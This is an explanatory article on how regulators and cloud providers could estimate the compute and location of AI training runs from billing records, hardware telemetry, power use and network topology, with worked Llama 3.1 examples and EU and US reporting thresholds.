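# Inferring compute use and the location of AI training runs from network layout and hardware telemetry

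## Training clusters and the records they leave

Developers train large AI models in data centres, where thousands of specialised processors work together for weeks or months. The processors constantly exchange data, so a training run depends on how the machines are wired together, which engineers call the topology. Network switches, power meters and the processors themselves also record readings, called telemetry, during the run. Someone who has both can try to work out which machines took part in a run, where they were and how much computation they did.

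Interest in the subject comes mainly from regulation. A United States executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), but it set out no method for checking the reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method based on records that companies renting out computing power already hold about their machines. From these records, the companies could probably estimate what kind of work a customer ran, and how much, without reading the customer's code or data.

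An AI accelerator, or chip for short, is the processor that does the arithmetic in a training run. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). A server holding several chips is a node, and a fast network joins nodes into a cluster. A job is a program that runs across one or more chips, and one training run may consist of several jobs.

### One training step

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them slightly in each of many thousands of steps. Each step has four parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how wrong its predictions are. In the backward pass, they work back through the model and calculate a gradient for every parameter, which shows how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*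 that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the exchange, chips that worked on different examples add their gradients together, typically through an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every chip with the same total. In the update, the chips use that total to make the same change to each copy of the model.

With N copies of the model, the simplest update is

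w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where w stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_N for the gradients from the N copies, and η for a small step size that the developer picks. No copy can work out w_new until it has the sum of everyone's gradients, and no copy can start the next step without w_new. Low-communication training loosens this by letting groups of chips work alone for many steps before they synchronise, but the ordinary method keeps all the chips in lockstep.

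*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips working in lockstep. One failed chip could force a restart of the whole job, and one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days, only 47 of them planned. When all the chips paused together, for instance to wait for a data exchange to finish, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts at once.

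Training requires every copy of a model to exchange data with the others. Inference, which means serving a finished model to users, does not, so an operator can run a thousand copies in a thousand places. Chips within a single copy still exchange data when the model is too big for one node and is spread over several. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes transfers of a few megabytes per operation when Meta serves some of its models this way.

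Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, combines training and inference. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers ran the initial training on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, then used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. In that second stage, they used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips for inference for every chip used for training. Most of the chips were therefore generating the model's attempts, and their activity would look much like that of chips serving users.

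### How developers divide the work, and which links carry it

Large models do not fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train them. Developers split the work across many chips in three main ways, and they usually use all three together.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch and then combine their gradients. This exchange moves a lot of data, but it can overlap with other calculations, so it can use the slower and longer routes between nodes.

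Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. The chips have to combine partial results inside every layer before they can go on, and Duan, Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) that this traffic is hard to overlap with computation. Developers therefore tend to keep it on the very fast links inside a single node.

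Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive blocks of layers to different groups of chips. Each group sends its intermediate results to the next and receives gradients back from it during the backward pass. Groups exchange data only at the boundaries between blocks, so the ordinary cluster network can carry this traffic between nodes.

In the main configuration of the Llama 3 run, Meta used groups of 8 chips for tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. The tensor-parallel group size matches the number of chips in one of Meta's servers. Each complete copy of the model took up 128 chips (8 × 16), or 16 servers, and the run had 128 copies. For very long texts, Meta also split each input among chips (context parallelism), a fourth dimension that *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a common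 extension of the other three.

This makes the traffic regular and sparse. A chip communicates only with the few partners that its place in the scheme requires, and these stay the same at every step. Duan and colleagues cite an analysis of training for a 175-billion-parameter model in which 99% of chip pairs exchanged no data.

The links come in two classes. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) uses the term scale-up domain for a set of chips joined by a very fast fabric inside one enclosure, and scale-out network for whatever connects those enclosures. It reports that the fabric has about ten times the bandwidth of the scale-out network. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a current system with 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip within a rack, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second between racks. In one direction, that is 900 gigabytes per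 second within a rack and 50 between racks, a factor of 18.

Distance also adds delay. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's clusters of more than 100,000 chips, messages between racks in the same zone of a building take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Messages between zones take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long.

Until recently, the fast domain was a single node. On the eight-chip nodes described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), any group of more than eight chips has to use the cluster network. Newer racks extend the fast domain beyond the node. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, described in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), 18 trays of four chips form a single fast domain of 72. Monitors on the cluster's switches record only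 the traffic that passes through those switches. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system for diagnosing slow training jobs from network data, could not observe tensor-parallel traffic because that traffic never left the machine. With 72 chips on the internal fabric, more of a run's communication can bypass the cluster's switches and go unrecorded, unless the operator also collects readings from the fabric inside the rack.

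### Five levels of record

Heim and colleagues sort what a compute provider (the company that runs the cluster) could know about a customer into five levels. They drew on privacy policies, published data and conversations with providers, so the column on data collection describes common practice around early 2024 and may not fit every company.

| Level | Examples | Who holds it | Already collected? | How easily could a customer alter it? |
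|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Provider | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Provider | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power consumption, bandwidth used between nodes | Provider | Yes, for maintenance | Possible by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Provider, where it monitors inside nodes | By some providers | Possible by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
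| Workload | Code, data, training settings | Customer | No | The customer controls it outright |

Billing records are the most reliable because the provider's own systems generate them, and a customer cannot use a machine that the provider has not assigned. They can show that a customer had 2,000 chips for a month, but not whether the chips trained one model, trained forty, or sat idle.

At the cluster level, the most useful record for tracing a job is the flow record, a log entry for a single transfer. Jiang and colleagues list its usual fields: start time, source, destination, the switches involved, size and duration, but not the content of the transfer. At the node level, Rahman and Tajdari worked with nine readings, taken once a second, that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and traffic between the chip and its host computer. Power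 data is available at both levels, since a provider can meter a whole node from outside or read the figure from each chip.

At these two levels, a customer who rents a node cannot edit the log of a switch that belongs to the provider, but can run the job differently so that an accurate log is misleading. Heim and colleagues expected this to slow the job down, but that was a judgement made in 2024, before there were systematic experiments on disguised training.

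Workload records would settle most questions directly, but providers design their services so that staff cannot normally inspect them, and customers would be unlikely to accept a service that allowed it. Confidential computing might offer a way around this, because it uses protected hardware to sign a statement about a job without revealing the rest of it. Heim and colleagues considered the technique unproven for this use.

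Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives nearly the same list for the monitoring layer that regulators could use soonest: hardware configuration, chip-hours, accelerator types, network topology, power draw and bandwidth use.

### Four questions to put to the records

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 nodes for two months, and a regulator wants to know whether a reportable training run took place on them.

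The network's topology and any partitions determine which machines *could* have shared a job. A partition is a setting in switches or network cards that stops one group of machines from reaching another. If the two halves of the rented nodes had no usable path between them, no ordinary training job ran across both.

Determining which machines actually shared a job requires evidence of traffic. All 1,000 nodes may have been able to reach one another, while the flow records show ten groups of 100 with no traffic between groups. The provider does not know these groupings in advance. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom work at Huawei Cloud, describe their platform as a black box whose engineers can see which machines each tenant has rented, but not how many jobs run on them or which machines belong to which job.

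Compute accounting estimates how much computation the machines performed. Multiplying the number of chips by hours and peak speed gives an upper limit, and hardware counters or power readings lower the estimate towards the actual amount. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total is useful even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because no single job can have used more than that total.

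Determining whether the job was training is a separate problem, called workload classification. The same chips could perform the same number of operations while training one large model, training several small ones or answering users' requests. Some scientific and graphics programs also use these chips.

Whether a reporting threshold for training runs applies depends on the answers to the last three questions together. Ten unconnected groups of 100 nodes might exceed the threshold in total without any one run coming near it, and a thousand busy nodes that only serve users fall outside the rule however much they compute. The layout question takes less work to answer, and the answer can rule machines out before anyone examines traffic logs.

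### Who controls the equipment

How reliable the answers are depends on who produced the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two situations. In one, a cloud provider monitors a customer that controls the programs it runs but not the host operating system, the hardware or the hypervisor (the software layer that lets a provider divide machines among customers). The provider owns the switches and meters and has no reason to doubt its own logs, but the customer may still disguise what its programs are doing.

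In the other situation, an outside verifier such as a regulator or a foreign government checks an operator who owns the machines. The operator controls the full software stack and could switch off a counter, change the number it returns or feed in invented data. A flow record that served as evidence in the first situation is therefore only the operator's claim in this one. Rahman and Tajdari say their method works in this case only if protected hardware rules out such tampering.

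These situations can overlap. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them, and some AI firms run their own data centres. A developer that acts as its own provider keeps the records of its own computing. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal use too, but a regulator who relies on the developer's records is much closer to the position of an outside verifier.

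Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what that verifier would need. It has to check that operators describe their declared work accurately and that no large amount of computing goes undeclared, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Their technical options are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Others have begun to test parts of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that both the chip and its host computer may be untrustworthy, and look for signs of activity in timing and memory behaviour. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a single chip's power draw with an external probe, whose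 readings the operator's software cannot falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. These are laboratory results, obtained at a far smaller scale than a cluster of 16,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect an operator to be able to circumvent the technical layers, on and off the chip, until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

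## What billing and purchase records show

A rental bill needs no sensor or network tap. Providers charge for machines by time, so they already know which machines each customer had and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States set a threshold in total operations, partly because providers bill in chip-hours (one chip for one hour) and can convert these into operations:

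upper limit in FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait. For the H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3, Nvidia gives a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. One H100 can therefore do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for other chips, so they reach only a share of their peak, called utilisation. Multiplying the upper limit by an assumed utilisation gives an estimate of the operations actually performed.

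Heim and colleagues use the term "theoretical compute budget" for a figure calculated this way, without hardware measurements. Its precision depends partly on the contract, because providers bill on-demand machines by units ranging from a second to an hour, and reserved machines by the day or month. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices use, so outsiders cannot check the billed usage.

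The upper limit is most useful for ruling out large training runs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 28 million H100-hours, even at full speed. Very few customers rent that much, and a provider can identify them from its billing records alone.

### The European Commission's counting method

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, so developers need a way to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. In an annex, the European Commission describes two methods. The hardware-based one is the calculation above with utilisation included:

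C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. In one worked example, for a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

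The architecture-based method starts from the model instead:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A provider that sees only bills knows neither P nor D, so it has to use the hardware-based method. The shortcut applies only to some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines both approaches and discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

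Developers may choose any method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This affects the upper limit, because the H100's peak doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and a bill does not record which format the customer used.

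The legal total and the bill also cover different work. Developers must include the compute they spent generating training text that is not publicly accessible, even for samples they discarded. They can leave out evaluations, exploratory research, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. A customer's bill includes this excluded work if it ran on the rented chips, so the bill can overstate the legal total.

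A rental bill can also understate the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 made up about 25% of its pre-training compute budget. GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the data. When a developer buys text from another company's model, the chip-hours used to generate it do not appear on the developer's rental bill.

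### A run with a published answer

Meta published both the hours and the operations for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, so the method can be checked against a known answer. Meta used its own custom-built cluster, according to the copy of the model card in Nvidia's catalogue. There was no rental bill, but the published hours are what one would have contained. Meta gives 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, which at peak speed comes to:

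30.84 million × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35% of the upper limit. Treating the upper limit as an estimate would wrongly put the run above a 10^26 FLOP threshold. To reach that threshold, the chips would have had to average 91% of their 16-bit peak over the hours counted, while Meta reports 38% to 43% during training.

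If the number format were unknown, the upper limit would rise to 2.2 × 10^26, and the run would reach the 10^26 threshold at 46% of the 8-bit peak. That is much closer to the utilisation developers achieve, so the hours alone would not be enough to determine whether the run crossed the threshold. They would be nearly conclusive for the European threshold of 10^25, because the run passes it at any utilisation above 9% of the 16-bit peak.

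The choice of utilisation matters a good deal even when the format is known. At the 50% in the Commission's example, the estimate is 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 30% margin extends down to 3.84 × 10^25, just above the published figure. Using Meta's own speed of 400 TFLOP/s per chip for the main configuration gives 4.4 × 10^25, which is still 17% above the published figure.

Two things probably explain most of this remaining gap. First, the chips were not training for all of the elapsed time; Meta puts effective training time at "higher than 90%". Second, the published total almost exactly matches 6 × P × D (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), which leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in the same text. The operation count in Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the same model works out about 9% higher per token. On that count, the run took 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 93% of what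 the chips would have done at 400 TFLOP/s for all of the hours, which fits Meta's figure for effective time.

The model card also gives hours for the two smaller models, each trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The last column of the table shows the architecture-based estimate divided by the upper limit.

| Model | H100-hours | Upper limit (16-bit) | 6 × P × D | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
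| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 5.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |

Meta's implied utilisations differ by a factor of 2.5, even though it used the same type of chip for each model. The smaller models may have trained less efficiently, or their hours may include work that the formula does not count, but Meta does not break the hours down. A regulator who assumed 50% utilisation for the 8B model would overestimate its compute by a factor of 3.6. A single assumed percentage is therefore unreliable, although this error would not push the 8B model over the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold, because its compute is far below both.

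### How many chips reach 10^26?

A footnote in Heim and colleagues applies the calculation in reverse. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation, they write, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s. At 989 TFLOP/s, the answer is about 38,000:

10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.34) ≈ 38,200 chips

Their number implies a peak speed of only about 630 TFLOP/s. The 34% looks reasonable, since the Llama 405B run averaged 35% of peak over all its hours, so something else must explain the difference. The footnote does not give a peak speed. Heim and colleagues may have had a slower version of the H100 in mind. They may also have applied the 34% only to hours when the job was running, and assumed that the chips would be idle for a little over a third of the 90 days. Or they may have added a deliberate safety margin.

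A provider that screens customers by size, with a cut-off of 60,000 chips, would not examine a customer who rented 45,000 for three months, even though those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation.

### Why the rate matters as well as the total

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal focused on total operations. A year later, Heim and colleagues argued that providers should also estimate throughput (operations per second). They were concerned about compute structuring, in which a customer trains one model in stages with several providers or accounts so that no single provider sees a reportable total. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes an average of about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A provider that hosted only one month of such a run would record a third of the total but would still observe the full rate of operations.

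The total can also mislead in the other direction. A company that rents 1,000 H100s continuously at 34% utilisation would accumulate 10^26 operations in a little over nine years, almost certainly spread over many unrelated jobs. A high rate and a large total together are therefore a better reason to look closer than either figure alone. A high rate by itself shows only that the customer could have run a large job.

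### Charges for moving data

Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues suggest that the volume and timing of this traffic could help show whether machines outside the cluster took part in a training run or in serving a model.

At two bytes per parameter, the finished Llama 405B model occupies about 0.8 terabytes, so copying it out of the cluster would hardly stand out. Bringing in the training text, at roughly four bytes per token, would mean transferring about 60 terabytes. But if Meta had split the run between two sites and exchanged full gradients after every step, each site would have sent about 0.8 terabytes per step, because a full set of gradients has one number for each parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a schedule of 1.2 million steps, so each site would have sent close to a million terabytes in total.

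A customer could not hide ordinary training across sites in a transfer bill of that size, but low-communication training would sharply reduce the volume. Charges are weaker evidence than the meter readings behind them, since a provider may carry some traffic for free. Small transfers are weak evidence of what a cluster is doing. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world, but a cluster answering short text questions may not exchange much either, and an idle one exchanges almost none.

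### What a bill leaves open

An investigator who had only the combined total for the Llama 3.1 family, 39.3 million H100-hours, could calculate an upper limit of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The investigator could not tell from that total that Meta trained three models, or that the largest took 78% of the hours.

A bill does not show whether chips were busy or idle. A customer who reserves machines for six months pays for the whole period, including the weeks when engineers are still preparing the data. On-demand rental gives better evidence of use, since customers have a reason to return machines they are not using, but a rented chip can still sit idle. Where a provider collects utilisation data from hardware counters, the measured rate can replace an assumed one.

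In 2024, Heim and colleagues took an order for tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network as a sign that the customer probably intended to train a large model. That sign may be weaker now, because inference can also take up much of a training run. The reinforcement learning stage of the Beam model used about 10,500 chips, mostly for inference, and the bill would look much the same if those chips had been serving users. So although Egan and Heim have a sound basis for measuring a customer's total use from billing data, assigning that use to particular jobs takes other records.

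### Chips that nobody rents

Some of the largest developers own their chips, so they receive no rental bill. Egan and Heim suggest that big technology companies could be required to monitor their internal use and keep records as a provider would. Without such a rule, an investigator has to start from purchases.

A purchase record can give the type of chip, the number and the delivery date, but not the hours of use. A safe upper limit on compute therefore has to assume that every chip has run continuously since it arrived, so the limit grows every day. A year of continuous work by the 16,384 chips in the Llama run would allow 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, over 13 times what Meta reported for the model. The number of chips bought can also be higher than the number used in a training run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the cluster held about 24,000 chips, and Meta used no more than about 16,000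 of them for pre-training.

Purchase records also don't show what happens to chips after the sale. Egan and Heim write that once a chip is exported, the seller cannot take it back or control what the buyer does with it, and that a buyer can combine chips from many small orders into one large system. A cloud provider can still see each customer's use and cut off access. Lease records show more than sales records because the start and end dates limit the possible hours of use, but if a company leases bare equipment and runs it in its own building, the lessor may have no record of use.

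Registers of whole clusters would avoid some of these problems. The 2023 executive order required owners to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Heim and colleagues warned that the rule would miss some clusters able to train frontier models. They calculated in a footnote that a cluster of 60,000 H100s, well below the limit, could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

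Electricity records can add information about use over time. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so the 28 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP at full speed would consume about 20 gigawatt-hours in the chips alone. If a site with only H100s used 5 gigawatt-hours over a given period, it is very unlikely to have completed a 16-bit run of that size in that time. The calculation is rough, because chips can do more work per unit of energy at lower speeds, and 8-bit arithmetic or newer chips would reduce the energy needed. High consumption is harder to interpret because a utility's meter records the whole site, including cooling, storage and other customers' machines. Heim and colleagues also note that a chip's power draw does not rise in simple proportion to its output.

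Some published energy figures are estimates rather than meter readings. Meta's model card uses the chips' peak power capacity, and the emissions it lists for the three Llama models are almost proportional to the chip-hours. A Hugging Face discussion page, *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training Llama 3.1?*, quotes the method for the earlier Llama 2 models. Meta also estimated power from the chips' rating for those models, and it left out cooling, network links and the rest of each server. Figures produced this way cannot be used to check the chip-hours because they are calculated from them. A utility's own readings can, because another company holds them and has its own reasons to keep them accurate.

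## Network layout: which machines could share a training job

A bill combines all of a customer's chips, but chips that cannot exchange data cannot work on the same job. Heim and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider that knows whether two nodes can communicate also knows whether they may have taken part in the same parallel job. Graph theory, the mathematics of networks, has standard methods for checking this across thousands of machines.

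### From a wiring map to possible groups

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw the map. Each chip, node and switch becomes a point, and each link becomes a line marked with its bandwidth.
2. Remove the connections that partitions block.
3. Find the connected groups. Start at any node, mark everything reachable from it, and start again from an unmarked node until none are left.
4. Within each group, find the places where bandwidth is narrowest.

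The third step is quick even for a very large cluster. The fourth takes more thought. Suppose an investigator divides a group of machines into two parts, A and B. Then

capacity(A, B) = the sum of the bandwidths of all links between A and B

A cut divides a network into two parts, and traffic between them can never exceed the total capacity of the links that cross it. The cut with the lowest capacity usually separates one server from everything else, so it measures only that server's own cables. The useful cuts leave many chips on both sides. There are too many cuts to check them all, since even 100 nodes allow more than 10^29, but operators build clusters in repeating blocks, and the bottlenecks nearly always lie between blocks. An investigator can therefore check the boundaries between racks, halls and buildings.

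Knowing which machines could share a job can lower the upper limit on training compute calculated from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 nodes, each with eight H100s, for two months. At the 16-bit peak, the 8,000 chips could perform 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, well above the European threshold of 10^25. If the network map shows ten groups of 100 nodes with no path between them, the limit for each group is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8.2 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers. Both limits are below the threshold, so no single job could have reached it.

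The developer could still save the model in one group and continue training it in another, splitting one run into several jobs. If only one group works on the model at a time, the limit for the run stays the same, because all ten groups are equally fast. The limit would rise if the other groups generated training text at the same time, because the compute used to generate it counts towards the European total and the work doesn't need a fast connection.

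### How operators wire clusters

The smallest blocks on the map are the fast domains inside servers and racks. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) lists several: eight H100s in one server at 3.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) per chip, 72 chips in an Nvidia GB200 rack at 7.2 Tbit/s per chip, and up to 256 chips in an earlier Nvidia system. Outside its domain, a chip typically has a 0.4 Tbit/s network connection, so on most maps bandwidth first drops at the edge of a server or rack.

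Beyond that edge, most clusters use a leaf-and-spine network. Servers plug into leaf switches, and every leaf switch connects to every spine switch, so any two servers have many routes between them. If the switches have 64 ports, an operator can use 32 of each leaf's ports for servers and 32 for spines. With 64 leaves and 32 spines, the network connects 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips at one port per chip, and all of them can send at full speed at once. A third layer of switches raises the maximum to 65,536 chips.

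Wang and colleagues put the cost of a network with full bandwidth between all of its 30,000 chips at $200 million, and its peak power demand at about 4.6 megawatts. To economise, operators often install less bandwidth between blocks of chips than within them, which is called oversubscription. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes blocks of 3,072 chips with full bandwidth inside each block and one-seventh of that between blocks. With a 400 Gbit/s connection, each chip gets about 57 Gbit/s when every chip in its block sends data to other blocks at once. In the newer network that Si and colleagues describe, Meta reduced the ratio from 1:7 to 1:2.8, which would give each chip about 143 Gbit/s with the same connections.

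Meta's newer network has three layers of switches in each building: one for the rack, one for the zone and one that joins the zones. The top layers of different buildings connect directly to each other at 1:2.8, the same ratio as between zones. Chips in separate buildings therefore have the same share of bandwidth as chips in separate zones of one building, so a search for places where bandwidth drops would not find the boundaries between buildings.

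A training job can cross an oversubscribed boundary. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, more than five of its 3,072-chip blocks, so the run had to cross the 1:7 boundary between blocks. A rule that treated each block as a separate cluster would have missed this run.

#### Rails

Many training clusters modify the leaf-and-spine design by grouping chips by their position in the server. The first chip of every server connects to one set of switches, the second chip to another, and so on. Chips in the same position form a rail, so a cluster of eight-chip servers has eight rails. Chips on the same rail reach each other through the rail's own switches, while traffic between rails goes through the spine.

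Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic for language models of up to a trillion parameters and found that none of that traffic had to cross the spine if the work was divided in the best way. They proposed removing the spine and estimated that this would cut the cost of the network by 38% to 77%. A chip on rail 1 could still send data to a chip on rail 2 of another server. It would pass the data over the fast links inside its own server to its neighbour on rail 2, which would send it on.

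This design can mislead an investigator who maps only the cluster's switches. For 1,000 eight-chip servers, that map would show eight unconnected groups of 1,000 chips each. Adding the links inside the servers merges them into one group of 8,000. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, require every chip to exchange data with every other. Wang and colleagues estimate that the detour through these links adds only 8.2% to 11.2% to the time this exchange takes. Nvidia's communication software already includes this kind of forwarding.

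#### Optical switches

An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet and forwards the packet accordingly. An optical circuit switch uses small mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, and the connection stays fixed until an operator moves the mirrors. Google uses optical circuit switches to connect blocks of 64 TPUs, its own accelerators. In its TPU v4 systems, an operator can combine 64 blocks into one machine of 4,096 chips or divide them into several smaller machines without recabling.

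For such a cluster, a map of every connection the mirrors could make shows the largest job the equipment allows. Establishing which blocks could have worked together at a given time requires a map of the connections in place then.

### Where operators get the map

On InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters, a program called the subnet manager maps the network as part of its normal work. It queries each device, follows every link, assigns addresses and calculates routes. The network cannot carry ordinary traffic until the subnet manager finishes, and it repeats the process when equipment changes. The cluster's operator therefore always has a list of the connected machines and switches.

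Ethernet networks have no equivalent requirement. Switches and network cards can send their identity to the device at the other end of each cable, usually with the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, and a central program can collect these messages. Equipment that does not send them is missing from the collected data, so operators also keep cabling plans and compare them with that data.

Neither source covers everything. The fast links inside servers and racks have their own management software, and training servers usually have another network for storage and administration. The map should include all of these connections, because two groups of machines separated on the training network may still be able to communicate, much more slowly, through the storage network.

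Cloud providers sometimes give customers part of the map, because a job runs faster on machines that are close together. Amazon's cloud service can list the network nodes above each rented machine, from the top layer down. Two machines with the same lowest node are close neighbours. The list does not include link bandwidths, so it helps with the third step of the procedure much more than with the fourth. Amazon also disguises the identifiers differently for each account, so lists from two accounts cannot show that their machines are neighbours. Amazon has the real identifiers and can make that comparison.

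### How partitions change the map

Providers rent parts of one physical network to many customers and use partitions to keep the customers separate. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager gives each network port one or more partition keys, and two ports can communicate only if they share one. On Ethernet, virtual networks do a similar job. An administrator can change either kind of partition in software, so machines in neighbouring racks that can't communicate one day may have a very fast connection the next.

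A partition prevents certain pairs of machines from communicating but leaves the cables in use, since the same cable may carry traffic for several customers. The investigator therefore has to map each partition separately, including only its members, and then look for machines that belong to more than one. Suppose partitions P and Q each contain 500 nodes and have one server in common. Software on that server could forward data from P to Q, so the procedure should join the two groups, with the server's bandwidth as the capacity between them.

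An InfiniBand partition can also have limited members, which can communicate with its full members but not with each other. A provider might make a storage server a full member and the customers' nodes limited members, so that the nodes can all read from storage but can't contact each other directly. Two nodes could still exchange data through files on the server if their access permissions let them open the same files. A network map does not show those permissions.

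Some divisions within a cluster don't prevent machines from sharing a training job. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs on a Microsoft cluster in late 2017. Microsoft had divided the cluster into 14 "virtual clusters", one for each production group. These were quotas in the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines), which lent idle chips to any group that needed more. An investigator who treated the virtual clusters as unconnected would have ruled out jobs that could have run.

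### How much bandwidth a job needs

Suppose two halves of a cluster train Llama 3.1 405B together. Each half first adds up its own gradients, then sends the total to the other half. With 16-bit numbers, a full set of gradients occupies 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes (GB), or 6,480 gigabits. If P is the number of parameters and B is the bandwidth between the halves in bits per second, the exchange takes

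t = 16 × P / B

That is about 65 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 0.65 seconds at 10 Tbit/s. The table gives the same calculation for the three Llama 3.1 models.

| Bandwidth between the halves | 8B model (16 GB) | 70B model (140 GB) | 405B model (810 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 1.3 s | 11 s | 65 s |
| 1 Tbit/s | 0.13 s | 1.1 s | 6.5 s |
| 10 Tbit/s | 0.013 s | 0.11 s | 0.65 s |

Suppose the arithmetic for one training step takes 10 seconds with both halves working. (Meta's published speed and largest batch imply about 6 seconds for its run.) At 10 Tbit/s, the exchange lengthens the step by at most 6.5%, and by less if it overlaps with the arithmetic. At 100 Gbit/s, the step takes 65 seconds even with perfect overlap, so a two-month run would take about 13 months.

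The job would run faster with one half switched off. A single half takes about 20 seconds for the same step and exchanges nothing across the slow link. Using both halves saves time only if the link carries more than about 324 Gbit/s when communication fully overlaps with computation, or 648 Gbit/s with no overlap. Both thresholds assume that the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else. They double if the developer sums gradients as 32-bit numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3.

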